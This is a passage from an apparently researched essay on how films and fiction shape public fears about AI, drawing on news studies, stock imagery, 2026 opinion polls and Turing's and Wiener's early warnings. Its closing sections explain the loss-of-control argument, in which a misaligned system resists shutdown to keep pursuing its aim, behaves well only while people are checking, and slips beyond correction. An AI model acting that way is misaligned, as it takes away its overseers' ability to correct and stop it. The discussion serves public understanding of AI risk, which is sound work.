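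British participants also found hope in fiction. They pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one, and they looked forward to cars that park themselves. They often treated the hopes in science fiction as realistic and the fears as silly. Their hopes were mostly for medical treatments and conveniences, much like the Hungarian students' dishwashing robots. This doesn't contradict the Budapest interviews, because Vicsek and Pinter had asked for something closer to a film with an enviable society, which is harder to find than one with an enviable gadget.

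Kitzinger later argued that science fiction serves as an alibi. In Pintér's summary of the argument, scientists who attribute public worries to films can dismiss those worries without discussing them. The focus groups give this some support, because participants who took a frightening story seriously usually justified doing so with real events, such as the harm caused by the drug thalidomide or the use of the atomic bomb. Someone who answers a question about AI with "the Matrix" may likewise be naming a worry about control that they could explain if asked, or they may have nothing more to say.

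### How alarmed the news is

Newspapers have long helped to spread names from films. Hughes and Kitzinger give "Nano Robocop threat" as an example of such a headline, which readers can recognise as bad news even if they don't know the film. Pintér describes research by Luke Goode suggesting that staged events, such as the humanoid robot Sophia's appearance at the United Nations, have a similar effect by blurring the difference between fiction and current technology.

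Frightening headlines were not typical of older AI coverage, though they are memorable. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz, 2022) sorted 4,968 German articles about AI from 2018 to 2021 into topics such as the economy, science and politics, and found little science fiction among them.

Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues (2019), in *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots*, scored the positive and negative words in news about robots from 2011 to 2018 and in tweets from 2018, then grouped texts with similar scores. Every group of news articles was neutral or positive on average, but one group, with about 10 per cent of the tweets, was negative. Conversation may therefore have been more negative than the news. However, the method is crude because it scores each word separately and would misread a good deal of sarcasm.

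The tone of AI news changed when ChatGPT appeared. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published in the six months before and the six months after the launch by 18 heavily visited English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, and the share containing language about danger, deception, crime or similar subjects rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

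Two people then independently read 400 sentences that contained such language, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. These shares apply only to sentences chosen for their language about danger, not to AI news as a whole.

Much of the new alarm concerned fraud, cheating in exams and other misuse by people. But the share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Film may matter most for these vaguer threats. A report about a forged voice on the telephone describes a specific danger, but a warning about "the dangers of AI" leaves people to fill in the details, and the Budapest interviews suggest that many would do so from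 a film. This remains a guess, because Ryazanov and colleagues did not study readers.

Alarm also varies by region. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) analysed 12,924 articles that 12 English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 4,000 were not mainly about AI and served as a comparison. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each article in a sentence, pick out keywords and classify the article as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the estimated chance that an article was negative.

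| Subject of article | North America | China, India and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 13–15% |
| Other subjects | 41% | 15–25% |

North American news was more negative than news elsewhere on every subject, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. Articles about AI in North America were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the generally negative tone. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from a habit of journalism, and only a little from a special worry about AI. The same models rated both the tone and the moral, so a bias in their ratings could have made the two look more closely related than they are.

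The words that set North American morals apart included "risk", "greed", "exploitation" and "bias". These are mostly complaints about what people and companies do with AI, and uprising stories are not an obvious source of them. By contrast, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a 2024 analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride, optimism and almost no discussion of risk.

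Hopeful coverage of AI still seems to be the more common kind worldwide. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, the media-monitoring company Carma studied 12,000 articles from 2025 and classed 57 per cent as positive. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive, which may partly explain the tone. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found that coverage was generally cautious and emphasised everyday uses over speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

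### Robots in the pictures

News articles about AI can carry science-fiction images even when their text has nothing to do with science fiction. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, lists the usual stock images as humanoid robots, blue backgrounds with floating letters and numbers, and robotic arms shaking hands with people. Most of the articles they illustrate are about finding patterns in data. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem compares this to putting a photograph of a pear on an article about apples.

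Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to sort pictures from a website that collects news about AI. They found that robots were the largest category and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Some pictures presented AI as a friend or rival of humans, and others relied on striking colours or celebrities.

In six national German newspapers and magazines, robots made up 16 per cent of the things shown in pictures with AI articles in 2019, but only 7 per cent in the year after ChatGPT's release. People made up about 45 per cent in both periods, usually because the article was about them. Nearly all the robots in the later period were still humanoid. These publications have picture editors, and small websites that need an illustration quickly may well choose differently.

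Technology may also keep the old pictures in circulation. AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025) describes a loop in which search engines and news feeds repeat the same style of image, and image generators then learn from the results and produce more of it. The style has also spread to pictures about ecology, where Martinez Agudelo (2026), in *Everything, eco-where, AI at once?*, found mechanical trees and falling green code. The code is the visual trademark of *The Matrix*, so readers may encounter a reference to the film without having seen it.

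The project Better Images of AI wants editors to stop using such pictures. It warns that drawing AI as a robot creates unrealistic expectations and hides the people who build the technology and are responsible for it. Dihal and Tania Duarte wrote its 2023 guide for people who make or choose pictures. It also offers alternative images under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse with credit. Martinez Agudelo's essay uses one by Duarte and Catherine Breslin, showing clouds made from close-up photographs of silicon on a blue background.

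It is uncertain whether better pictures would make anyone less afraid, since Bingaman and colleagues found that images of Skynet and Ultron had no detectable effect without a frightening text beside them. Accuracy is a reason to use better pictures either way, because a photograph of a warehouse full of servers gives readers a rough idea of what a chatbot runs on, while a metal face gives them a wrong one. The silicon clouds are less clear, and a hurried reader might not connect them with AI.

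## Fear of AI in opinion surveys, by year and country

Many people already picture AI as a robot, much like the metal faces in stock pictures. In a survey published in 2019, Cave and colleagues asked people in the United Kingdom how they would describe artificial intelligence to a friend, and a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots. About 42 per cent described computers that think, learn or make decisions, which is a fair account. Others expressed only a feeling, and 36 wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

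Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and all the works they named were films or television series. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), about a robot boy who wants to be loved, was named most often, with six mentions. *The Terminator* had two. But people were asked what AI is, not where their ideas about it came from, so films probably influenced many more than 14.

The full sample of 1,078 people came from a market research panel and was weighted to match the population. Those who had heard of AI judged eight statements, one for each of the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. They said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, rated their feelings about it on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and rated how likely it was to come true. In the table, "concern" covers the three most concerned points on the scale,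 and "likely" covers the three highest likelihood ratings.

| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Strengthen military power (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 30% |
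| Let us live for ever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The statement for uprising does not mention a revolt. Computers "more powerful than us" could mean Skynet, or just machines that do most things better than people. The 45 per cent who were concerned may therefore include many who did not expect machines to attack anyone. The statement for obsolescence combines jobs with relationships and socialising, which Cave and colleagues admit was an oversight, so the 51 per cent cannot all be put down to worry about work.

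Some people worried about ideas they had not heard before. Only 13 per cent had come across the idea that AI might make us more machine than human, but 38 per cent found it worrying. Across the four fears, recognition ranged from 13 to 55 per cent, while concern ranged only from 38 to 51 per cent. This suggests that people did not worry mainly because they had heard a story many times. However, these totals do not show whether the people who recognised an idea were the ones who worried about it.

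Cave and colleagues were also surprised that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of computers becoming more powerful than humans (39 per cent against 47 per cent). They had expected the opposite because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with pictures of the Terminator.

### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters now ask more directly about the end of humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut asked Americans how concerned they were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent.

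A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably say they are "somewhat concerned" about something that could "potentially" happen. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) takes the figure to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems right, but the question did not measure how large they think the risk is.

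Two other polls that autumn did ask about extinction. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 adults by the research firm Public First for Politico, with answers graded from moderate risk to near certainty. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an Ipsos survey for ABC News and *The Washington Post* that asked people to rate several dangers, including extinction.

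| What Americans said about AI and humanity | Pollster (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very concerned that it could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity | Public First, September | 63% |
| At least a significant risk that it will destroy humanity | Public First, September | 37% |
| A high risk of human extinction | Ipsos, October | 33% |
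| It will almost certainly destroy humanity | Public First, September | 17% |

Public First and Ipsos asked different questions of different samples, and both found that about a third of Americans see a large risk, which is the most useful result here. The 17 per cent is more doubtful, because some people who answer online polls pick dramatic answers without meaning them. Roser leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed.

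Offering a middle answer in surveys about AI mostly reduces the number of optimists. In June 2026 Pew found that 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally both. When Ipsos asked whether AI is good or bad for society, 57 per cent said bad and 42 per cent said good. Pessimists made up just over half in both surveys. The questions differ in other ways too, but it looks as if many people who lean towards AI when they have to choose would pick a middle answer if they could.

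The wording of a survey question matters less when people have made up their minds. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The share who thought AI was moving too fast was practically the same in both, even though 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

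AI researchers' answers also give different impressions depending on the question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 of them in summer 2024 what one thing worried them most. Only 3 per cent named a threat to human existence, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 7 per cent jobs. One researcher was worried about people using systems much stupider than HAL or Skynet for their own benefit, not about a rogue AI.

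In a survey of AI researchers published in September 2026, by contrast, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 10 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they could foresee the future and hide how unsure the researchers are. The two results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe may still worry most about fraud because it is already happening. AI also improved a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

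### Jobs, misuse and takeover

When pollsters offer a list of dangers, extinction tends to come near the bottom. In the Ipsos survey, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 54 per cent saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Some 62 per cent saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI, almost twice the share that feared extinction. Butler imagined a similar dependence on machines in *Erewhon*.

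Even people who think AI could do terrible harm tend to worry more about humans misusing it than about machines acting for themselves. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Many of the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival were therefore probably thinking of something other than an uprising.

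Job losses and loss of control ranked closer together in the Associated Press and NORC poll. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Because the question was about what the government should do, people could want a takeover prevented without thinking one was likely.

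In Britain, the main fear about AI seems to be job losses. In May 2026, King's College London published a survey of more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public. Desmarais's *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* reports that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of job losses and more than half expected widespread unemployment. One in five thought it could lead to civil unrest. Employers were more hopeful than the public, although 22 per cent of them said they had already hired less or cut posts because of AI.

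Questions about particular uses of AI give little sign that humanlike machines are especially unpopular. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, asked a British panel about eight uses and subtracted each person's concern from the benefit they saw, which gave a score between −3 and +3. Assessing cancer risk from scans scored about 1.3 among people with left-wing views and 1.4 among people with right-wing views. Driverless cars scored −0.7 with both groups. Robotic care assistants, the use closest to an artificial human, scored −0.1 on the left and 0 on the right. Mental health chatbots, which have no body, scored lower than the care assistants.

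### Does the West fear robots while Japan loves them?

Many people explain fear of robots as a Western habit. The best-known version of this idea comes from Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher who worked for Sony, the maker of the robot dog Aibo. Kaplan (2004), in *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?*, argued that Westerners use machines to understand themselves. Once engineers had invented the pump, for example, people could explain the heart as a pump. The comparison becomes uncomfortable when machines begin to do things that only humans could do before, because each new machine leaves less that is special about being human. Making a humanlike machine then feels like breaking a taboo, and in stories from *Frankenstein* onwards, the people who do it are punished.

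In Kaplan's account, Japanese culture separates the natural from the artificial less strictly than Western culture does, so building a humanlike machine is a respectable way to discover the laws of nature. A robot and its owner are subject to the same moral rules as everyone else. Mori, who proposed the uncanny valley, argued something similar in his book *The Buddha in the Robot*. Kaplan thought that the Japanese lacked a taboo against such machines, not that they loved robots more than Westerners do. They could still have ordinary worries about cost, safety or laziness.

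In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (2011), Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues tested Kaplan's argument by asking 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan open-ended questions, and found the opposite of what it would predict. When asked how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread, 51.5 per cent of the British participants said nothing negative, compared with 29.4 per cent of the Japanese. The Japanese were also much more likely to worry about effects on people's minds and relationships, such as laziness or less human contact (38 per cent, compared with 13).

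Another answer in the same survey fits Kaplan's argument better. Among those who named tasks that robots should not do, 71 per cent of the British ruled out work that needs human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, compared with 41 per cent of the Japanese. The rest mostly objected to crime and war, which would also be wrong for a human.

The British result may partly reflect how the researchers recruited participants. People who had taken part in earlier robot experiments passed the questionnaire to friends, colleagues and classmates, so the sample may have included unusually many people who were comfortable with robots. In Japan, students filled it in at the end of lectures and employees received it by post. In a later online survey by members of the same team, the British were instead more negative about humanoid robots than the Japanese (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, *Differences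 on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*).

Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) compared seven countries in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*. Their 467 participants rated 14 statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions", on a five-point scale, where a higher average meant a more negative attitude. Americans were the least negative about dealing with robots, averaging 1.49. The British (1.67) and the Japanese (1.75) did not differ significantly, and Germans averaged 2.10. The Japanese were the most uneasy about robots and emotion, but they differed significantly only from the Germans.

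Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese are not as positive about robots as the stereotype suggests. Their figures don't support the opposite stereotype either, since Japan was close to Britain on all three groups of statements. The study is weak evidence about what whole nations think, because about half the participants came from online communities of Aibo fans, who liked robots more than the others did, and only 21 participants were Mexican, the nationality with the most negative average.

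In *My Boss the Computer* (2021), Mantello, Ho and colleagues found a clearer difference between regions when they asked students about software that hires and monitors employees. In their 2020 survey, 64 per cent of Japanese students trusted such software, while 75 per cent of European and North American students were worried or neutral. But all 1,015 students attended one international university in Japan, so the Westerners had chosen to live there, and "worried or neutral" combines two different attitudes.

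Fiction is an unlikely reason for these differences. Syrdal and colleagues also asked participants where their ideas came from, and 57 per cent of the British who answered and 68 per cent of the Japanese named only fiction. Robots in Japanese fiction are usually described as friendlier, yet the Japanese participants volunteered more worries.

### Optimism and fear in the same country

Large surveys show that enthusiasm for AI and fear of it can coexist. The 2026 edition of Ipsos' survey, which covers 32 countries, asked whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. According to The Korea Times, 85 per cent agreed in China, 80 per cent in India and 77 per cent in Indonesia, compared with 38 per cent in the United States and similarly low shares in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Only half of Japanese respondents agreed, so the results do not divide simply between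 East and West.

For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. On a scale from 0 to 100, average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

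| Country | More benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2026) | Fear of AI in six occupations (Dong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | Among the lowest |
| India | 80% | Among the highest |
| Japan | About half | Among the lowest |
| United States | 38% | Among the highest |

Indians may expect a lot from AI products and still not want an AI judge, and the Japanese may be calm about AI without expecting much from it. Opinions may also have changed between the two surveys.

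Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the qualities the job needs, such as warmth in a care worker or fairness in a judge. In their results, each extra quality that a person thought AI could match was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale. The number of matched qualities explained only 0.4 per cent of the difference between individuals, but about 40 per cent of the difference in average fear across countries and occupations. China, Japan and Turkey did not follow the pattern. AI judges were the most or second most feared use in all 20 countries, and people feared them more than the theory predicted. National income, religiosity and individualism were not significantly related to fear in any of the occupations.

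A more ordinary theory is that people fear what they do not know. According to Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, many people distrusted computers at first but later accepted them as useful tools. Bartneck and colleagues similarly found that people who had played with an Aibo were more positive about robots. But Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that a 2026 Gallup study of 37 countries found that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more afraid for the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Even so, positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

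The Korea Times article suggests that AI appeals to people when it provides expertise they lack and threatens them when it replaces expertise they already have. An accountant in New York could feel threatened by a tool that lets someone in Cairo do the same work for far less money. But the article also cites a 2025 Quinnipiac poll that fits this idea poorly. Among Americans with household incomes above $200,000, 60 per cent thought AI would help them more than it hurt them in everyday life. Only 26 per cent of those with household incomes below $50,000 thought so.

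### Can old films explain new fears?

Americans have quickly become more negative about AI. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, about twice as many people were more concerned than excited about AI as the reverse. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, although Pew had slightly changed the wording. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2024, then rose to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026.

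Famous films about hostile machines such as *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* came out before 2000 and were as easy to watch in 2024 as in 2026, so they cannot by themselves explain a rise of 20 percentage points between those years. New films and series could in principle explain it, but Brewer and colleagues found that people who watched a lot of science fiction in 2020 had not become detectably less supportive of AI six months later.

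The timing of the increase suggests that worry about jobs contributed to it. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported in March 2026 that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points to 70 per cent. Quinnipiac repeated the question about harm and good in September, after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, and the figure was practically unchanged at 53 per cent. This suggests that the warnings did not make people more pessimistic by reminding them of Skynet, though they may have increased fear of extinction, which the question did not cover.

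Differences between Democrats and Republicans are also hard to trace to films, since both have had the same ones to watch. In the Ipsos survey, 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The parties do have different leaders, and President Donald Trump, a Republican, has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

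Films may better explain why the idea of a takeover was already familiar. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters found that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten human existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In 2026, a similar share, 73 per cent, were concerned about human survival. The questions differ, and a think tank that favours caution about AI commissioned the earlier poll, but fear of extinction, loosely defined, may not have risen much. Few voters in 2023 could have based this fear on their own experience of chatbots. Fiction is one plausible source, and prominent AI scientists' public warnings that spring are another.

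People also use films to express worries they have for other reasons. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. He said AI would keep evolving and there was nothing he could do to control it. In the British survey of 2019, 62 per cent of respondents also felt unable to influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old to be heard or lacked the expertise, and others thought that nobody would ask them or that the technology would advance whatever anyone did.

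## The rebellion story in arguments about AI risk

Scientists were using stories to discuss thinking machines when only a handful of computers existed. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had developed the theory behind the general-purpose computer, gave a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and consider the consequences. Such machines would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he said, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". People should then expect the machines to take control, he argued, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a nation destroys its machines to avoid being ruled by them.

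### Turing and the "monster in control"

Newspapers alarmed the public about computers in the late 1940s and early 1950s, some twenty years before HAL and more than thirty before Skynet. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* collects examples. Journalists warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". When a pilot version of Turing's ACE computer went on show, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". HAL and Skynet can't have caused this alarm, but the word "monster" suggests that *Frankenstein* played some part.

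An Oxford University Press blog post, adapted from one hosted by ETH Zürich, argues that Turing was mocking such fears, and takes his reference to Butler's satire as a sign of irony. Turing certainly enjoyed teasing people. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, and he told a newspaper that another machine would best appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

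Despite the irony, Turing seems to have meant the forecast and to have found the outrage funny. In another BBC talk that year, he said that people might keep control by cutting the machines' electricity when it mattered, but that the human species would still feel "greatly humbled". Oxford University Press reports that he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote", but his full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that it could certainly give people anxiety. He had made much the same argument every year since 1947, which suggests he was serious.

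The same blog post uses Turing's caution about dates to argue that the time for planning is far off. In 1952 he thought a computer would need at least a hundred years to pass his test, in which it must seem human in conversation. Today's chatbots make that estimate look much too long.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Turing used *Erewhon* to say where machines might end up, and Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), used stories to explain how things would go wrong. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by disputing the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It chose moves by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move,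 then adjusted the weights by studying which past games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat its programmer.

The checkers program never broke a rule, but Wiener argued that its programmer could no longer predict its moves and might not understand one until the game was over. This is harmless in checkers, but he expected the military to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

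Wiener illustrated the problem of speed with the enchanted broom of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". In the poem, the magician returns in time and knows the words that stop it. If the boy had had to search his master's library for the right spell, Wiener wrote, he might have drowned before he found it. So a machine's users need a way to stop it, and they must also learn in time that they should. Wiener compared users who don't to a patient whose muscles are sound but whose nerves no longer report where his legs are, so he falls over. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

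W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" shows how the order itself can be the problem. A couple ask a wish-granting paw for £200, then learn that machinery at the factory where their son works has killed him and that the company is offering them £200 in sympathy. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that magic of this kind "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine set to win a war game would pursue whatever the rules counted as victory, even if its own side were wiped out, unless someone had included survival in the definition. He had made the point more generally in 1960, writing that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

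AI researchers now call this kind of failure misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Wiener also explained that badly stated purposes had rarely mattered before because people lacked the power to carry out their mistakes thoroughly.

Wiener's choice of stories was less careful than his argument. He listed the genie of the *Arabian Nights* as an example of literal-minded magic, but that genie has spent centuries in a jar and vows to kill whoever frees him, which is closer to a grudge than to literal obedience. He cited Čapek's robots as perfect subordinates who never talk back, without mentioning that they massacre humans. He put the golem in the title of his 1964 book and called the machine its modern counterpart, but he compared the two as things that people create and did not use the golem to explain literal obedience.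 He also wrote as if Rabbi Loew really had impressed the emperor with his clay man, although the legend is not known in print before the 1830s.

Wiener had another argument that is closer to an uprising story. A slaveholder wants a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful, but also obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", Wiener wrote, and he imagined clever Greek slaves quietly running the lives of duller Roman masters. He thought Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines became more capable. Cave and Dihal later found the same conflicted desire in fiction, but as an argument about machines it is weaker than the monkey's paw. The Greek slaves had purposes of their own before anyone bought them. Someone who thinks machines will have no purposes of their own can reject the comparison, but still has to worry about a machine that does exactly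 what it was told.

### The film plot and the argument for loss of control

Present-day warnings about AI owe more to stories of wishes that go wrong, such as "The Monkey's Paw", than to stories of clever slaves who rebel. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two of the best-known warnings from 2025, the scenario "AI 2027" and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It traces both to an argument made by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. In this argument, machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until some are far more intelligent than any person and have aims that differ from ours, with fatal results.

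A more modest version of the argument leaves out the runaway improvement and ends with people losing control, whether or not anyone dies. The table compares its steps with the *Terminator* films.

| Step | *The Terminator* films | The argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The military puts Skynet in charge of its strategic weapons | AI systems become better than people at planning and acting in areas that matter |
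| Aim | Skynet becomes self-aware and treats all people as a threat | Training leaves a system with an aim that differs from the one its developers wanted |
| Resistance | Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off | A system can usually achieve its aim more easily if it stays switched on and keeps its resources |
| Failure to stop it | Skynet launches its missiles too quickly | People notice too late, or depend on the system too much to do without it |
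| Result | War with metal soldiers | People can no longer correct the system, with or without violence |

The first step is a forecast about technology, and the second depends on how developers make AI systems. Developers train a modern system on examples and reward the behaviour they like, rather than writing its aim line by line, so what it learns can match their wishes in every case they tested and differ from them elsewhere. Wiener's checkers program learned to win, exactly as its programmer wanted, because winning is easy to define, much easier than being helpful or honest.

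The third step is the easiest to mistake for a film plot, because a machine that resists being switched off sounds like HAL pleading for its life. But any machine, including HAL, could resist without feeling fear, because staying on is useful for nearly any job. Whether real systems reason this way depends on their training. A developer could also reward a system for accepting interruption, so the step describes a tendency to guard against rather than a certainty.

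The strongest objections concern the second and last steps. An aim that is slightly wrong might do only slight harm, in which case developers could notice it and retrain the system. Defenders of the argument reply with Wiener's point that a small error in a system's aim matters more as the system becomes better able to act on it. They add that a capable system might behave well only while people are checking. They must also explain why people would fail to keep a working off switch. One answer is that the system might act too fast for people to intervene. Another is the dependence that Butler described, since people would hesitate to switch off a system that runs hospitals.

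El Louadi disputes every step of the longer argument. If he is right that machines will not improve themselves explosively, the forecast's timetable is too short, and people will have more time to react. The modest version of the argument would still stand, on a longer timetable. To refute it too, he would have to show that capable systems will have the aims their makers intended or that people will reliably catch the ones that don't.

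The argument that AI could be dangerous doesn't require a machine to hate anyone. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, says that nearly all careful accounts of superhuman AI reject the idea of a robot uprising and see the danger in a machine's indifference to people. A firm that drains a marsh to build houses can kill the frogs without wishing them harm. The argument doesn't require consciousness either, since a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being aware of the game. It also doesn't require a body, because software can move money, write messages and persuade or pay people to do what it cannot do itself.

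Eden overstates the contrast with film a little. He describes Skynet as malevolent, but its motives in the first two films, a defence task taken too far and self-preservation, closely resemble those in the serious argument. The films get the fighting wrong. Skynet sends a man-shaped robot to shoot one woman and fails, because the story needs a struggle that people could win. A system far more capable than its makers would have little reason to start a gunfight, and people might not realise that there was a conflict.

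### "That's just science fiction"

Some critics think the resemblance to fiction is enough to dismiss the forecast. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion piece in a London business newspaper, mocks Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. It calls the idea "very early science fiction", straight out of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", and concludes that AI rebelling against us is "just science fiction".

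The comparison with Goethe's poem is correct, and Wiener had made it decades earlier. It shows that a poet noticed the problem before engineers did, but not whether engineers will have the problem.

A story is evidence for a forecast only if people are more likely to write it when the forecast is true. Čapek knew nothing about computers in 1920, so he would have written *R.U.R.* whether or not machines a century later were going to be dangerous. The play therefore should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of the danger. H. G. Wells wrote about an invasion from Mars in 1898 and atomic bombs in 1914. The bombs were later built and no Martians were found, but the novels were no guide to which would happen. Fiction could bear on the forecast only if it changed how the machines behave.

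Stories can help explain why a particular person believes something. Someone whose only reason for fearing AI is *The Terminator* has no good reason, even if other people do. A vivid scene is easy to recall, which can make an event seem more likely than it is, and this can affect AI researchers too. That is a reason to state the steps of the argument plainly and test each one without mentioning a film, but it does not show that any step is false.

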